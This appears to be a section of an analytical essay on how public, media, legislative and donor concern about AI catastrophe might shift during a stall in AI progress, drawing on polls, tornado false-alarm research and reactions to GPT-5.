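After its peak in April 2023, extinction concern in YouGov's polls fell by 10 points in 20 months. General unease in Pew's polls fell by 2 points in the 22 months after August 2023, which is within the margin of error. If both fell at the same rates during a two-year stall:

extinction concern: 10 ÷ 20 × 24 = 12 points

general unease: 2 ÷ 22 × 24 ≈ 2 points

Starting from the figures for spring and summer 2026, extinction concern would drop from 45% to 33%, and general unease from 52% to 50%.

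This is an illustration, not a forecast. AI was improving throughout both periods, so the falls can't show how people react when it stops. The extinction figure also depends on only a few polls. The margin of error for the 10-point fall is about 4 points, so the projected loss could be anywhere from 7 to 17 points. A bigger problem is the choice of dates, because 20 months from a peak to a trough is the steepest long stretch in the series. Other stretches give very different answers:

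| Stretch of YouGov's extinction series | Change | Same rate over two years |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to December 2024 | 46% to 36% | 12-point fall |
| April 2023 to April 2026 | 46% to 45% | 1-point fall |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | 43% to 45% | 5-point rise |

The last row covers the lull after GPT-5, so it resembles a stall most closely, but its 2-point rise could easily be chance.

Concern also can't keep falling at a constant rate. At half a point a month, it would go from 45% to zero in seven and a half years. It would probably level off above 10%, since about that many people in 2023 said they were concerned about every cause of extinction on YouGov's list. The starting level is also uncertain, and concern might have further to fall if a stall began just after a frightening month like September 2026.

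### What each hypothesis predicts

The three hypotheses about the public can also apply to the other groups that respond to AI, though each group has its own reasons for paying attention.

| Group | Tracking | Ratchet | Warning-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Extinction concern falls | Little change | Falls only if prominent warnings become rarer |
| News media | Catastrophe becomes a smaller share of AI coverage | The share holds, even if AI coverage shrinks | The share rises and falls with the warnings |
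| Legislators | Sponsors let bills on catastrophic risk lapse | Sponsors reintroduce them | Bills and hearings follow new warnings |
| AI safety donors and recruits | Donations and job applications fall | Both hold steady | Both depend on whether well-known people keep warning |

If most of the public believed AI had stalled, steady concern about extinction would refute tracking, and a clear fall would refute the ratchet. Pollsters would therefore have to ask about AI's pace as well as its dangers. Averaging three polls at the start of the stall and three at the end would cut the margin of error for a change from about 6 percentage points to about 3. The warning-driven account would be wrong if concern fell while experts were warning as loudly as before, or held steady long after they had stopped.

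To test these accounts in the news media, someone would have to measure what share of AI articles are about losing control of AI. A steady share through the stall would refute tracking, and a falling share would refute the ratchet. If the share moved independently of the warnings, that would refute the warning-driven account. Journalists changed the subject quickly after GPT-5. Two weeks after the release, Hiltzik (2025) wrote in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash* that the idea of AI's relentless march toward threatening humanity had come to "a screeching halt". Hiltzik added that most people not deeply involved with AI might not have noticed, and the polls suggest this was right.

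Congress provides a convenient test because sponsors have to reintroduce unpassed bills every two years. If most sponsors still in office reintroduced their bills on catastrophic risk during a stall, the tracking account would be wrong about legislators. If most let their bills lapse, the ratchet account would be wrong about them. A burst of new bills without any new warning would count against the warning-driven account.

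Donations to AI safety are harder to interpret. Many donors made their money in technology, so a crash would leave them with less to give even if they were as worried as ever. Job applications would be a better measure, though they also depend on how many other jobs are available. If people who believed AI had stalled kept applying at the same rate, that would count against tracking. A sharp drop in applications would count against the ratchet, and also against the warning-driven account if the warnings had continued.

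The lull after GPT-5 did not drive away the best-known people in the field. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, whom critics sometimes call "doomers". Most of those asked said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later, but they remained committed to the cause. But famous advocates are the most invested in that cause, and a student choosing a career might react differently.

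A longer lull could do more to weaken concern among insiders. In June 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that the AI safety community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation felt much the same in 2028. Valentine compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising in pitch but is really repeating. The post was meant as a commitment that people could hold each other to later. AI has since changed so much that Valentine's condition looks unlikely to be met, but a stall might prompt similar proposals.

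### What could keep people worried

Job losses could continue through a stall as employers adopt the AI that already exists. Pessimism about AI's effect on the economy persisted through the last lull. A month after GPT-5's release, YouGov found that 44% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy and 13% a positive one. In February 2026 the figures were 45% and 16%.

An accident could also attract attention when there are no new models. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager named Adam Raine. These reports came about three weeks after GPT-5, just as other journalists were writing about an AI bubble. People evidently didn't need to be impressed by AI's progress to look up AI regulation. Searches for "AI extinction"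 stayed very low, though, so an accident may raise concern only about that kind of accident.

Laws could either sustain concern or reduce it. A regulator that had to test models and publish reports on incidents would keep giving journalists something to write about, but it might also reassure people, as the nuclear test ban seems to have done.

Party identity could keep one party's supporters worried about AI, as it seems to have done with climate change. But AI is not yet strongly polarizing, according to Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about jobs. The lack of polarization makes it easier to pass a law with votes from both parties, but it also leaves both parties with little reason to keep raising the subject in a year when AI seems to stall.

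Politicians may be more divided than voters. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that AI safety already has a reputation in Washington as a Biden-era attempt to regulate technology. If AI stalled, officials who saw AI safety that way would have an easy reason to drop it. Republicans have backed safety bills since the summer of 2026, which suggests that the reputation can change, but those bills followed alarming incidents.

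### From fear to anger about waste

If AI seemed to stall, people might stop worrying that it will become too powerful and start resenting how much money was spent on it. There are already signs of this. In February 2026, six months into the lull after GPT-5, YouGov found that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% about the right amount and 4% too little.

YouGov didn't ask for reasons, but the 54% probably includes people with different complaints. Some may think AI is a waste of money, while others may think it works well enough to take their jobs. A stall would give the first group a much stronger case, especially if pension funds lost money or households were still paying higher electricity bills for unneeded data centers.

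Pew's question might not show such a change. Someone who used to find AI frightening and exciting, and now finds it expensive and disappointing, could switch from "equally concerned and excited" to "more concerned". The "more concerned" share could therefore stay at 52%, or even rise, while fewer people feared what AI might become. Something like this may have happened in Britain, where excitement about AI products fell sharply after 2023 but nervousness hardly changed.

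Anger about waste would help campaigns against data centers, but it would do little to build support for rules on testing AI for loss of control. A voter who thinks AI is an overpriced chatbot has no obvious reason to want the government to require those tests.

### Would people say that experts had cried wolf?

Some prominent warnings now include dates, so a stall would make them look wrong. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes two from November 2026. The AI Futures Project, which publishes the quarterly forecast updates, expects that sometime in 2027 an AI will be able to match the researchers at a leading company. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally.

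A quiet year should damage these two forecasts by different amounts. Shlegeris's own figure implies that nothing so drastic will happen four times out of five. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Shlegeris is right about the 20% and that a skeptic is right to say 1%. After a year without a disaster, the chance that Shlegeris was right is:

0.5 × 0.80 ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 45%

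The listener's confidence should drop only from 50% to 45%. Confidence in a forecast that something will probably happen in 2027 should drop much more if it doesn't happen. Few people reason this way, and many would remember only that somebody had predicted doom.

Marcus warned of this reaction in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, which argued that overselling near-term AI had made the companies richer and governments more eager to use an unreliable technology, and might lead to a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrived. Part of this argument is now out of date. In the summer of 2025, Marcus saw no sign that language models could outcompete human scientists outside menial work, and about a year later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But the worry about credibility doesn't depend on Marcus being right about the technology.

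### What false alarms do to tornado warnings

Most of the research on whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings is about the weather. The results are mixed, even though about three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which should make such an effect easy to see.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people in counties that had recently had tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. If the estimate is per percentage point, a false alarm rate 10 points higher reduces the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. Yet people hardly noticed the false alarms. When asked to rate their frequency from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, and the actual rate in a person's county did not predict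 the answer. People who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms.

But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the Southeast. In the average respondent's county, 87% or 88% of the warnings had been false alarms, yet neither that rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

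Both studies relied on people's own accounts of what they had done. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) avoided this problem by counting deaths and injuries, and found more of them where false alarms were more common, even after allowing for tornado strength. In a controlled experiment described in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants decided whether to salt icy roads on the advice of a computer program. They followed the advice less when 38 of its 56 recommendations were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate, and warnings worked better when they included a probability.

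So false alarms probably do some damage, but much less than the fable suggests. False alarms about AI could do more, because everyone knows that tornadoes are real, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Slowing down AI could also cost companies billions of dollars, while taking shelter takes a few minutes. On the other hand, most warnings about AI have no deadline, so they never clearly turn out to be false, as a tornado warning can within an hour or so.

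Experts who avoid warning about AI for fear of looking foolish could also lose credibility if a disaster follows. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. A briefing from the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) suggests that agencies can limit skepticism by being open. For AI forecasters, that would mean publishing what they got wrong and why.

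### What people said after GPT-5

The lull after GPT-5 was a small test of the cried-wolf argument. In *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, Lichtenberg (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote within days of the release that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks argued that the leading models performed about equally well, with none racing ahead, and that AI still needed people to set its goals and check its work. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

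Sacks's first point is weak evidence of a slowdown, because several companies can improve quickly at the same pace. It's also doubtful that GPT-5 changed Sacks's mind. The administration had published an AI strategy in July that favored rapid development, so the disappointing release may only have given its advisers a new argument for what they already wanted.

Transformer predicted that policymakers would believe the slowdown story and that preparing for powerful AI would seem less urgent. The prediction was right about the White House advisers but not about everyone. Within two months, two senators had introduced a bill to test advanced AI for loss of control, and California had a new safety law. Public fear of extinction from AI was no lower the next spring.

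When *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved the scenario's dates later, Marcus treated this as a vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. But by April 2026, Kokotajlo was moving dates earlier again. A real two-year stall would give critics much longer to make their case.

People also accuse experts of crying wolf when AI is advancing quickly. In October 2026, a month after the Navier–Stokes solution, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones complained in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) that technology executives had announced unimaginable dangers for years and that none had arrived. Jones was writing for a group that campaigns against AI's everyday harms. A stall would strengthen this argument, but people who already distrust AI companies can make it without one.

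### What advocates could do about it

One strategy is to pass lasting measures before attention fades. *Radical Optionality* partly supports this, arguing that uncertainty about AI tempts governments to wait but that delay has its own risks. Agencies created during earlier alarms often lasted after the alarm had passed. But a hurried law may fit the AI of that year badly. A law that lets a regulator update its tests would stay useful longer than one that lists particular dangers.

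Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* proposes that advocates make what progress they can while arguing for more and preparing detailed plans for when an incident or a startling new capability makes politicians interested. This strategy suits a stall well, because writing a plan doesn't require public support. Jain reported that Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's June 2026 poll, likewise worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters.

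Others want to stop tying the case for concern to short timelines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in an interview with Obsolete that concern about AI "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI would deserve far more work even if it were up to 30 years away. Marcus expected AGI to take longer than most safety advocates did, but he also wants much more safety work and thinks even 10 or 20 years is not a lot of time.

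Dropping the short deadlines might lose little public support. In the experiment by Menon and Zhang, people who read that AI would take jobs by 2026 were no more supportive of government action than people who read that it would do so by 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suggest that the 2060 forecast may have caused more worry because it was more believable. But forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers next year can't honestly leave out the date, and if they are right, a case for concern that doesn't depend on the pace of progress would badly understate the urgency.

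*From Catastrophic to Concrete* goes further and recommends campaigning on harms that people can already see. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children motivated them most, and extinction motivated them least in every demographic group. These harms would persist through a stall, so the campaign would not depend on new models. The risk is that if parents won strict rules on chatbots for teenagers, politicians could then say they had dealt with AI.

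### Would a stall buy time?

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, responded to the slower progress of 2025 with "Thank God we have more time". If progress really stopped, safety researchers could keep working without the danger growing. A stall might therefore help even if it made people less worried.

If concern fell during a two-year stall and safety research shrank by 30% as a result, researchers would still do 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 years' worth of work at the old rate before AI started to improve again. If research stayed 30% smaller afterward, the field would lose 0.3 years' worth of work each year, and these losses would take nearly five years to cancel the gain. This calculation leaves out laws, which could also be fewer if the public paid less attention.

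The gain would be smaller if the stall ended with a new method that made AI work differently, because some of the safety research done on older systems would no longer apply. Companies might also have built up a large stock of computer chips during the stall, which would let them put the new method to use very quickly.

If AI only appeared to have stalled, the danger would keep growing while donors, recruits and politicians lost interest. They might not learn that AI was still advancing until a company released a much more capable model or a model caused an accident.
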